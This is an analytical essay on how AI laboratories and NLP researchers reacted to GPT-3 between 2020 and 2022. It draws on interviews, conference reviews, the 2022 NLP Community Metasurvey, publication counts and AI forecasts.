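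DeepMind (2021) introduced the research as "part of a broader portfolio", and Oriol Vinyals, one of its senior researchers, told Fortune (2021) that the laboratory did not think language or scale was the only way forward. DeepMind's own results supported this view. While Gopher was training, DeepMind announced that AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had won an international contest by a wide margin. AlphaFold depended on a design made specifically for proteins, so within the same few weeks DeepMind had strong evidence both for scaling up language models and for designing systems around a particular problem.

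DeepMind's Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible, but increasing model size helped much less with logic and mathematics than with reading comprehension or fact-checking. Gopher scored 23.7% on multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, about the same as guessing among four answers. It scored 71.6% on the high-school English exams where GPT-3 had scored 46.8%. Having 1.6 times as many parameters is unlikely to explain all of that improvement, and the choice of training text or the way the questions were asked probably helped.

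The prediction error of DeepMind's models followed a scaling law fairly well from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher's error was noticeably higher than the law implied. Rae and colleagues thought that either they had trained Gopher for too short a time or the law no longer held at that size. DeepMind's research on Chinchilla, published in March 2022, supported the first explanation. Readers in December 2021 could not have known which explanation was right, so Rae was somewhat more confident at the briefing than his graphs justified.

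Hassabis has since said that he had not expected this approach to work. Mallaby (2026) reports his reasons in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind written with extensive access to him. One was that a language model has no direct experience of the world, much as Bender and Koller had argued about their octopus. Hassabis now thinks models pick up some of that experience indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had it.

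His other reason was the variety of human life. In *The Infinity Machine*, he says he would once have called the number of possible human behaviours "semi-infinite", perhaps $10^{50}$ bits of information, and so thought that no collection of text could cover more than a tiny part of it. He told Mallaby that a few trillion tokens turned out to be enough for a model to understand nearly all of human experience. He had expected the result to be "pathetic", and he calls language models "unreasonably effective".

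These are memories from years later, and Hassabis mentions trillions of tokens, so he had newer models than GPT-3 in mind. They are still fairly credible, because people who misremember their old opinions usually make themselves look wiser than they were. They also fit Mallaby's report, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work at the time as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while.

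Of the large established laboratories, DeepMind changed course most clearly. Its leader, Hassabis, doubted that training on text would lead very far, but DeepMind trained a model larger than GPT-3 within seven months. He could approve that without believing in the scaling hypothesis, because a few million dollars was a small price for finding out whether a competitor was right.

### Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia

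Facebook's two most senior AI executives, Yann LeCun and Jerome Pesenti, both criticised GPT-3 in public. Pesenti had already questioned whether scaling could continue in an interview with *Wired* in December 2019. He agreed that larger models worked better, but said the cost of the leading experiments was rising tenfold every year. He thought experiments costing hundreds of millions of dollars would never happen because nobody could afford them.

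The company's models were consistent with that view. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, it released a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters. The largest dense language model in its December 2021 paper had 13 billion, fewer than Turing-NLG. Branwen had dismissed Facebook's laboratory as "irrelevant and uninterested" in scaling, and the evidence from the first year and a half after GPT-3 supports him.

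Facebook was nonetheless preparing to train larger models. In January 2022 it announced a supercomputer meant for models with more than a trillion parameters, but it said it had decided in early 2020 to build it, so GPT-3 was probably not the reason. By November 2021 its engineers had also begun training OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. They released it to researchers in May 2022 with a log of what had gone wrong. GPT-3 did eventually influence what Facebook built, but people outside the company could not have known this by the end of 2021.

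Microsoft and Nvidia were already convinced that large language models were worth building. Each had held the record for the largest language model of its type before GPT-3, and their joint model, Megatron-Turing, combined the names and software of their earlier projects.

Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in India, told Quanta Magazine that the company's leaders let researchers know early on what was coming. She found it exciting, but compared it to being on "some rocket being thrown from Earth to the moon" and having to keep checking that you are still going in the right direction. Her description suggests that GPT-3 greatly sped up work at Microsoft, though the company had already chosen its direction.

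### Developers in China and South Korea

Branwen was unsure about China in 2020. He thought he saw more interest in general intelligence and less hostility to scaling there than in the West, and he pointed out that Baidu had published one of the first papers on scaling laws, in 2017. But he suspected that Chinese companies could earn so much from surveillance and online shopping that they would neglect everything else.

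By the end of 2021, four of the seven dense models larger than GPT-3 had come from China or South Korea, and their developers often named GPT-3 as the model they wanted to match. In December 2020, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI published a Chinese-language model with 2.6 billion parameters. They wrote that GPT-3 had attracted a lot of attention for what it could do with a few examples, but that OpenAI had trained it mostly on English and had not released its parameters.

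The government-backed Beijing academy had started its Wu Dao project in October 2020. When it presented Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that the way to artificial general intelligence was through big models and big computers. This is nearly the scaling hypothesis, and no executive at Google or DeepMind had said anything so direct in public. Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but it was a sparse model, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

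Naver, which runs South Korea's most popular search engine, installed a supercomputer in October 2020 and announced a language model called HyperCLOVA in May 2021. Its researchers described a version with 82 billion parameters as a Korean variant of GPT-3. The company said it had trained the model on 6,500 times as much Korean text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and argued that South Korea should not have to depend on foreign companies for this technology.

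That argument is good evidence that GPT-3 impressed Naver, but it has little to do with whether larger models will keep improving. To want a Korean version, a company only has to believe that the existing GPT-3 is worth having. Some developers, including Huawei, Inspur and Nvidia, also had hardware to sell, and a very large model advertised the machines that had trained it. Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its own processors, and Inspur is one of the largest makers of servers.

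In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that the samples he had seen from PanGu and Wu Dao were "generally underwhelming". He wondered how much of China's research on sparse models was worthless, and later added a note saying that much of it was. He also admitted that the language barrier and the companies' secrecy made the work very hard to judge from outside. Quality matters less for judging whether companies believed in such models, since a company that spends heavily on a mediocre one has still decided that they are worth the money.

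GPT-3 seems to have changed the direction of research at Naver, Huawei and the Beijing academy, none of which had previously competed to build the largest language models. Baidu and Alibaba had worked on language models for longer, and GPT-3 probably led them to continue that work on a larger scale.

### EleutherAI, Anthropic, AI21 and Cohere

EleutherAI is the most direct response to GPT-3 on the list. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service, to build a copy of GPT-3 that anyone could use. Leahy was already interested in large models before GPT-3 and had tried to reproduce GPT-2 as a student the year before. The volunteers had almost no budget and relied on computing power that companies donated.

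EleutherAI, which began when a few people met online in the summer of 2020, had not built a model as large as GPT-3 by the end of 2021. Its GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many. Its training dataset, the Pile, had a wider effect. As Rae and colleagues mention, Microsoft and Nvidia used it to train Megatron-Turing, and DeepMind used it to test Gopher.

Anthropic's founders had helped to make GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left in December 2020 and started the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann were among the GPT-3 paper's first authors, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws. On 28 May 2021, the company announced that it had raised $124 million to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand.

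Amodei has since said that Anthropic's founders believed models would keep improving as developers put more computation into them, but that scale alone would not make the models safe. GPT-3 strengthened the first belief and made the second more urgent, but Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted its gains before anyone trained it. Anthropic is therefore better evidence that investors had changed their minds about scale than that its founders had. Investors gave the company $124 million when it had no product, largely because of who its founders were and what they had built. By December 2021 Anthropic had trained a model with 52 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, and used it for research on making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

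AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, both existed before GPT-3. AI21's founders started it in 2017 believing that neural networks would have to be combined with older methods of explicit reasoning. GPT-3 led them to change what they sold, and in August 2021 they opened their language model Jurassic-1 to any developer who signed up, three months before OpenAI abolished its own waiting list. The founders still held their original view, and in 2022 they published a design that connected a language model to separate programs for tasks such as arithmetic.

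Aidan Gomez, one of the inventors of the transformer, started Cohere with two friends in 2019. The company raised $40 million in September 2021 and launched its own paid API that November. Cohere predated GPT-3, but OpenAI's API had shown that developers would pay to use another company's language model, which probably made it easier for Cohere to raise money.

### How Branwen's prediction did

Branwen was wrong by his own indicator. Of the seven dense models larger than GPT-3, only Gopher and Megatron-Turing came from laboratories he had expected to be involved. Huawei, Naver, AI21, Inspur and Baidu built the other five. Salesforce and the Allen Institute, which he had also expected to be involved, announced nothing of that size.

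He had also doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race, and that prediction was more accurate. Megatron-Turing, the largest dense model of the period, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its developers trained it on 270 billion tokens, which took about 2.7 times as much computation as GPT-3. The computation used for the largest projects had earlier been doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate it would have grown about 28-fold in the 16 months between the two announcements. Nobody tried to build the model a hundred times larger that Andy Jones had feared and Branwen had thought affordable. Most developers stopped at models slightly larger than GPT-3, at least for the time being, as one would expect of companies that wanted to catch up with OpenAI and felt no urgency to test how far scaling could go.

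His prediction that few would change course may also not have been wrong, because he wrote of "research philosophies", which may mean what researchers believed rather than what they built. DeepMind and AI21 matched GPT-3 while saying that scale was not enough, and Naver's main argument was about the Korean language. In May 2022 Branwen still called scaling "a minority paradigm" among researchers, although he was delighted with what the large laboratories were doing. Executives began to talk as if they were in an arms race only after ChatGPT came out. Some months after its release, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime", and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

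## How many researchers changed their minds, and when

Changes of mind among researchers are harder to trace than a company's decision to build a large model, because researchers change their minds individually and most leave no record of it. The researchers with the most reason to react to GPT-3 worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Some of them have described their reactions in interviews, several hundred answered a 2022 survey that covered scaling, and their papers show which models they used.

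### What language researchers remember

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers about how language models had changed their field. Several remembered GPT-3 as a shock, usually because they had tried it themselves.

Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to the API and gave GPT-3 the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, wanted to expose GPT-3 as "a party trick". He expected it to fail some logic questions, which would prove that it had only memorised its training text. After several attempts, he admitted to his research group that he had been wrong.

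Potts's change of mind is stronger evidence than simple admiration, because he expected the opposite result and chose the test himself. But he does not quote his questions, and Kevin Lacker found failures without much trouble that same summer.

Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in language models, thought GPT-3 was "still broken" but found its improvement over GPT-2 exciting. She judged about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge it produced to be good, compared with "near zero" for GPT-2. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had judged GPT-3's commonsense mistakes far more harshly.

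Callison-Burch, Potts and Choi were at least partly impressed by GPT-3, but none says it led them to expect much more from larger models. Callison-Burch says GPT-3 prepared him for ChatGPT two years later, but that he did not anticipate ChatGPT.

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, had come to expect more from larger models before GPT-3. He often checked the results submitted to benchmark leaderboards, and noticed that more and more of the best ones came from old or simple ideas on a larger scale. Most people around him assumed that transformers would not get much better than Google's BERT without new breakthroughs. Bowman concluded that scale would largely determine how much the models improved, and began to wonder what would happen if the trend continued for a few more years.

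Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, was impressed by GPT-3 without believing in scaling. He remembers GPT-3 as a kind of secret, because he could amaze people just by bringing them over to his laptop. At his first conference, in 2022, he thought that the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence were "completely crazy", and he dismissed them until ChatGPT came out that November.

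The only clear case of spending in these interviews also came after ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that ChatGPT revealed a huge gap between OpenAI and everyone else, and that his institute began planning its own models right afterwards. The institute released one, OLMo, in 2024.

All of these people spoke after ChatGPT had made GPT-3 look like the start of something enormous, which probably makes their early shock seem clearer and more important than it felt in 2020. Quanta also chose whom to interview, so we can't infer much about the field from the proportion of converts among the 19. The admissions of error are the most believable part, because Dugan gains nothing by saying that he dismissed the people who turned out to be right, and Potts describes trying and failing to make a machine look bad.

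Even so, Dugan may misremember some details. He recalls that the organisers of a 2022 survey of the field distributed it largely at that first conference, and that he could see the field dividing into sides as he read it on his phone. A questionnaire doesn't show how many people hold each opinion, so he may be combining this memory with the results, which came out later. The survey's records also show that only 3% of qualifying respondents had heard of it through advertising at the conference.

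The interviewees agree most closely that the change at the end of 2022 was sudden. Beltagy remembers people at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference held a week after ChatGPT's release, asking whether that conference would be the last. R. Thomas McCoy, who remembers everyone gossiping about the GPT-3 paper, says that ChatGPT eliminated entire types of research. Such alarm over a more polished system of the same family suggests that most of the field had not already drawn those conclusions from GPT-3.

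### A best-paper award

Reviews from 2020 record what researchers thought at the time, so they don't rely on memory. The GPT-3 paper went to four referees at NeurIPS, and the one who called it "seminal" also offered to fight for its acceptance and recommended it for the best-paper award. Within months of the paper's release, this referee saw in its results a hint of what large-scale training would soon make possible, perhaps in combination with images or other kinds of data.

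The other three referees were less certain what the paper by Brown and colleagues proved. One wrote that either large transformers could reason surprisingly well just by "crunching data" or the field's tests were too easy, and that either conclusion would lead to useful work. Another found the few-shot method impressive but pointed out that GPT-2 had already used it. The most sceptical called the gains "not that surprising", since the model had more data, parameters and computing power than rival models. The same referee asked whether a model a thousand times larger would keep improving at the same rate, which the paper's results could not show.

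In its summary of the reviews, the conference recommended accepting the paper by Brown and colleagues for its strong experiments, but called its scientific insights limited and its contribution "largely engineering". Guy Van den Broeck had made nearly the same complaint in his skyscraper comparison.

In December 2020, NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards. The conference had accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions that year. A committee of five researchers narrowed the 30 papers with the highest review scores to nine, ranked them and met to choose the winners. Its criteria included whether a paper was unexpected, whether it might change how people think, and whether it was scientific and reproducible. The committee called few-shot learning at this size "a very surprising result" that was likely to last, and also praised the paper's long discussion of social effects.

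The award is good evidence that influential people in machine learning were impressed within seven months. But it reflects the judgment of five people, and even reviewers who wanted to accept the paper disagreed about whether its main result was surprising.

In July 2020 the computational linguists at ACL gave their award for best theme paper to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's paper about the octopus. Researchers had submitted the competing papers before GPT-3 was public, so the award could not have been a judgment of GPT-3, and it doesn't show that linguists rejected the model while machine learning researchers embraced it.

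### "API science"

Some researchers who thought GPT-3 was impressive still did not want to study it. Bowman recalls that for a while colleagues "really frowned upon" publishing studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembers people dismissing such work as "API science". They argued that experiments on a product were not reproducible and so were not science. Others answered that researchers had to study the most advanced models, which were now behind an API.

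Anna Rogers, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, had considered building another benchmark but no longer saw the point. She could learn something about GPT-3 by testing whether it could continue a given string of characters, but she did not regard that as a research question and called it "product testing for free".

Critics objected partly to OpenAI's ownership of GPT-3 and partly to the limits on how they could study it. Researchers could download BERT, examine its parameters and run the same experiment again years later. They could do none of this with GPT-3, which OpenAI could change or remove at any time. For these reasons, a researcher could think GPT-3 was capable, be fully convinced of the benefits of scale, and still publish nothing about the model.

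Researchers were still arguing about closed models in 2023. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Most doubted that experiments on closed models such as GPT-3 were scientifically valid. One who worked on large models in industry compared them to the Large Hadron Collider, which almost nobody can build but a whole field uses. The comparison leaves out that public institutions run the collider and physicists have a say in its design. In an April 2023 article, summarised by Willison (2023), Rogers proposed that referees should not require comparisons with models that are neither open nor reasonably reproducible.

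Later events have supported the critics on reproducibility. OpenAI withdrew Codex, its model for writing code, in 2023. After researchers complained, it offered them access through an application process that AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised as opaque and temporary. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked whether the models used in NLP papers still existed. Among the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third had relied on at least one that the company had since shut down, so nobody can now repeat those experiments through an official service. Many researchers used closed models despite the criticism, and almost half of the papers published from 2023 onwards did so.

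### A new name for large models

In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report of over 200 pages. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and gave BERT, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as examples. Potts co-wrote the report about a year after he had tried to expose GPT-3 as a trick.

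"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" attributed the models' new abilities to their scale. Its main example of an ability that nobody had specifically trained was GPT-3's few-shot prompting. It also warned that so many systems now depended on a few models that a flaw in one could spread to every system built on it. The paper used the word "foundation" to suggest that the models were central but incomplete, and said that nobody clearly understood how they worked or when they failed.

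Stanford had also set up a research centre on the subject, so the report is evidence that a leading university was reorganising some of its work around large models. It is weaker evidence that the authors expected ever larger models to keep improving, since researchers can also study foundation models because they are dangerous, poorly understood or already widely used. The definition also covers BERT, which had changed NLP research before GPT-3 existed, so GPT-3 was not the only cause of the reorganisation.

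### The 2022 survey

The best measure of opinion before ChatGPT is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael, Bowman and nine others ran in May and June 2022 and reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements. They called it a metasurvey because they also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree.

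The survey was meant for active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in ACL's conferences or journals in the previous three years. The organizers counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the definition, about 5% of the target population.

The 327 respondents volunteered, so the percentages may be less accurate than those from a random sample of the same size, which would be within about five points. Of the respondents, 37% had heard of the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL's members, while people from the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Only 3% of respondents came from China. In all, 73% worked or studied in academia, and 67% were men, roughly the same proportion as at an ACL conference in 2017.

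Some of these imbalances probably affected the answers about language models. For example, 61% of respondents in the United States thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, compared with 31% in Europe. The survey may therefore overstate how optimistic the field was about such models.

The table gives the results most directly related to scaling. It excludes people who said they were uninformed, that the question was badly posed, or that they preferred not to answer.

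| Statement, in shortened form | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards artificial general intelligence | 57% | Similar |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
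| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

The first result had the largest gap in the survey, 30 points, between the share of respondents who agreed and the share they guessed would agree. The 17% also fits Gwern Branwen's remark in May 2022 that scaling was still a minority view among researchers. But it should be read cautiously, because the full statement was very strong. It said that, with the computing and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP.

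Respondents had to disagree with the statement if they could think of a single important problem that needed a new technique. They could expect every new model for the next twenty years to be much better than the last and still disagree because they thought reliable legal advice would require something else. Even people who built large models could reasonably disagree, and GPT-3's developers had doubted that scale alone would be enough.

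The 57% result is evidence of a milder belief. Since only 17% accepted the strong statement, at least about 40% of respondents must have seen recent large models as significant steps towards general intelligence without thinking that scale would solve everything. However, Michael and colleagues deliberately did not define artificial general intelligence, and the "recent developments" they asked about included reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as well as language models. A respondent could also think that the latest models were a great advance but that the next ones would bring little.

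At least 29% of respondents must have thought both that the field focused too much on scale and that its large models were significant steps towards general intelligence, because 72% held the first view and 57% held the second. People who said there was too much focus on scale also tended to say that private companies had too much influence and that the energy used in training was a major concern. They may have objected to who could afford the research, or to what it displaced, without expecting it to fail.

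None of the survey's statements was simply that larger models would keep improving, which is the belief GPT-3 is supposed to have spread. The survey also took place two years after GPT-3 and did not record respondents' earlier views. Respondents had already seen Google's much larger PaLM, so even a perfect measure of opinion in June 2022 could not have shown how much of it was due to GPT-3.

The guesses suggest that NLP researchers believed many of their peers were enthusiastic about scale. Some of the 47% is probably an artefact, because respondents picked from five ranges and someone with no idea would tend to choose the middle one, which counted as 50%. The same tendency may explain why they underestimated the share who thought there was too much focus on benchmarks, which was 88%.

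A separate question, about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, is less open to this problem because respondents had to rank the answers by popularity. They expected more computing and data to be the most popular answer, but better formulation of problems and tasks came first, with 33%. Similarly, many researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that others valued scaling up, but few valued it highly as a research contribution themselves. Vocal enthusiasts, especially on Twitter, had apparently made it look as if more researchers had changed their minds than really had.

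Researchers' opinions were more varied than the neat split between believers and sceptics that several people described to Quanta. Michael and colleagues looked for groups of opinions that tended to go together. The clearest group, which they named "scaling maximalism", combined confidence that language models could understand language with less concern about scale and energy use. It accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in people's answers, so much of their disagreement had little to do with it.

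### What researchers put in their papers

Publications are useful for dating this change because they have dates and do not depend on memory. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched 7,650 papers from three leading NLP conferences for the term "language model" and its common abbreviations. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Conference | Papers | Share that mention language models |
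|---|---:|---:|
| ACL 2020 | 778 | 35% |
| EMNLP 2020 | 750 | 45% |
| NAACL 2021 | 477 | 50% |
| ACL 2021 | 709 | 47% |
| EMNLP 2021 | 846 | 54% |
| ACL 2022 | 700 | 58% |
| NAACL 2022 | 442 | 64% |
| EMNLP 2022 | 827 | 69% |
| ACL 2023 | 1,074 | 74% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 1,047 | 84% |

The share rose steadily, and nothing in the series looks like a turning point caused by GPT-3. One of the two largest increases, about ten points, came between ACL and EMNLP in 2020. Conferences collect papers months before they meet, so researchers had written most of those EMNLP papers before they could try GPT-3.

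The growth in 2020 had more to do with BERT than with GPT-3. Zhu and Rzeszotarski also counted how often papers named particular models, grouping each model with later ones based on it. At EMNLP 2020, BERT and its relatives received 55% of the mentions and the GPT family only 5%. By EMNLP 2023, the GPT family led with 30%, against 25% for BERT's. That reversal cannot be credited to GPT-3 alone, because the GPT family includes newer models such as GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT had come out a year earlier.

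Another of their measures, how often the average paper used the term "language model", changed before ChatGPT. Through 2021 it rose only about as much as expected from the growing share of papers on the subject. From 2022 it rose much faster, and by the end of 2023 it was 168% above the expected level. The timing could reflect a delayed effect of GPT-3, with researchers starting to treat language models as a subject in themselves. It could also reflect the many large models that other laboratories announced in 2021, and a word count cannot separate the two effects.

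BERT was far ahead of GPT-3 in citations, which matches the early mentions of models. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research, cited the BERT paper. In the years they covered, only two other papers passed 20% in a single year: the one that introduced the transformer and one on an older way of representing words as numbers. The GPT-3 paper therefore never passed 20% in those years. People can cite a paper without using its model, so citations measure attention rather than use.

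The most useful count is of the models that researchers ran. Dong and colleagues used a language model to list every model used in each of 74,029 papers from the same archive, published from 2018 to mid-2026. In a hand check of 100 papers, 94.6% of the listed models were correct. They found that 20,575 papers used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including 47.8% of the 42,019 papers published since the start of 2023. That leaves about 500 of the 32,010 papers from 2018 to 2022, or 1.6%.

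Most of the 32,010 papers came out before researchers could have used GPT-3 in a published experiment, so 1.6% understates its share in the years when they could. The three conferences that Zhu and Rzeszotarski studied published about 4,000 papers in 2021 and 2022. If all 500 GPT-3 papers had appeared there in those two years, they would have been one in eight. That is an upper limit, because the archive contains many more papers than those 4,000. At the same conferences, 33% of papers used a closed model in 2023 and 62% did in 2024.

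This publication measure best separates GPT-3 from its successors. Before ChatGPT, outsiders who wanted a closed language model mostly had to use GPT-3 or OpenAI's later versions of it. Some of the 500 papers must have used those later versions or a company's own private model, so probably even fewer used the original GPT-3. Widespread use of closed models in NLP research began with ChatGPT.

The 500 papers leave out some of the researchers GPT-3 convinced. Researchers faced a waiting list and the cost of access, and some expected referees to be hostile to "API science". Callison-Burch had his crisis while experimenting at his own computer, and none of these counts would include that.

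Dong and colleagues also measured how evenly use was spread across institutions, on a scale from zero (all institutions use a type of model equally) to one (a single institution accounts for all use). Closed models scored 0.98 in 2021, while BERT and similar models stayed near 0.81. So few papers used closed models that most institutions cannot have used one, which would have made the score high in any case. A few well-connected groups may also have had most of the access.

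### Forecasts from before and after GPT-3

Forecasts about future AI come closest to measuring whether people expected progress to continue. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open since 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Forecasters predict the date when someone will announce a system that meets a modest standard of general ability.

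The Decoder later reported that the combined forecast had moved to January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020. The article's illustration came from Midjourney, an image generator launched in 2022, so forecasters had at least two more years of new systems to react to. The people making the forecasts had also changed, since anyone can join the site.

The forecasts were also less certain than a single date suggests. At another time, when the site listed 1,663 forecasters for the question, the median estimate was May 2027, with a 25% chance of a date before the end of 2025 and a 25% chance of one after May 2030. Separating GPT-3's effect on the Metaculus forecasts from that of later models would require comparing the forecasts week by week in the summer of 2020. Some LessWrong readers wrote down their probabilities before and after reading the GPT-3 paper, which allows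 a much cleaner comparison, but only a few did so.

Surveys of AI experts cover a larger and less self-selected group. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, and her colleagues ran surveys in 2016 and in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. The 352 experts in the 2016 survey thought that AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by 2023, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. An expert who held that view could have been impressed by GPT-3's prose in 2020 without revising any forecast.

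The main question in these surveys was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In both 2016 and 2022, the combined answers gave this an even chance of happening by about 2060. BERT, GPT-3 and the large models of 2021 all came out between the two surveys, so if GPT-3 made many experts expect general AI much sooner, something else must have offset it. But different people answered each time, and the question was about a distant goal, so a moderate change of mind about language models might not have shown up in the answers. In the next survey, in autumn 2023, answers to the same question put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022.
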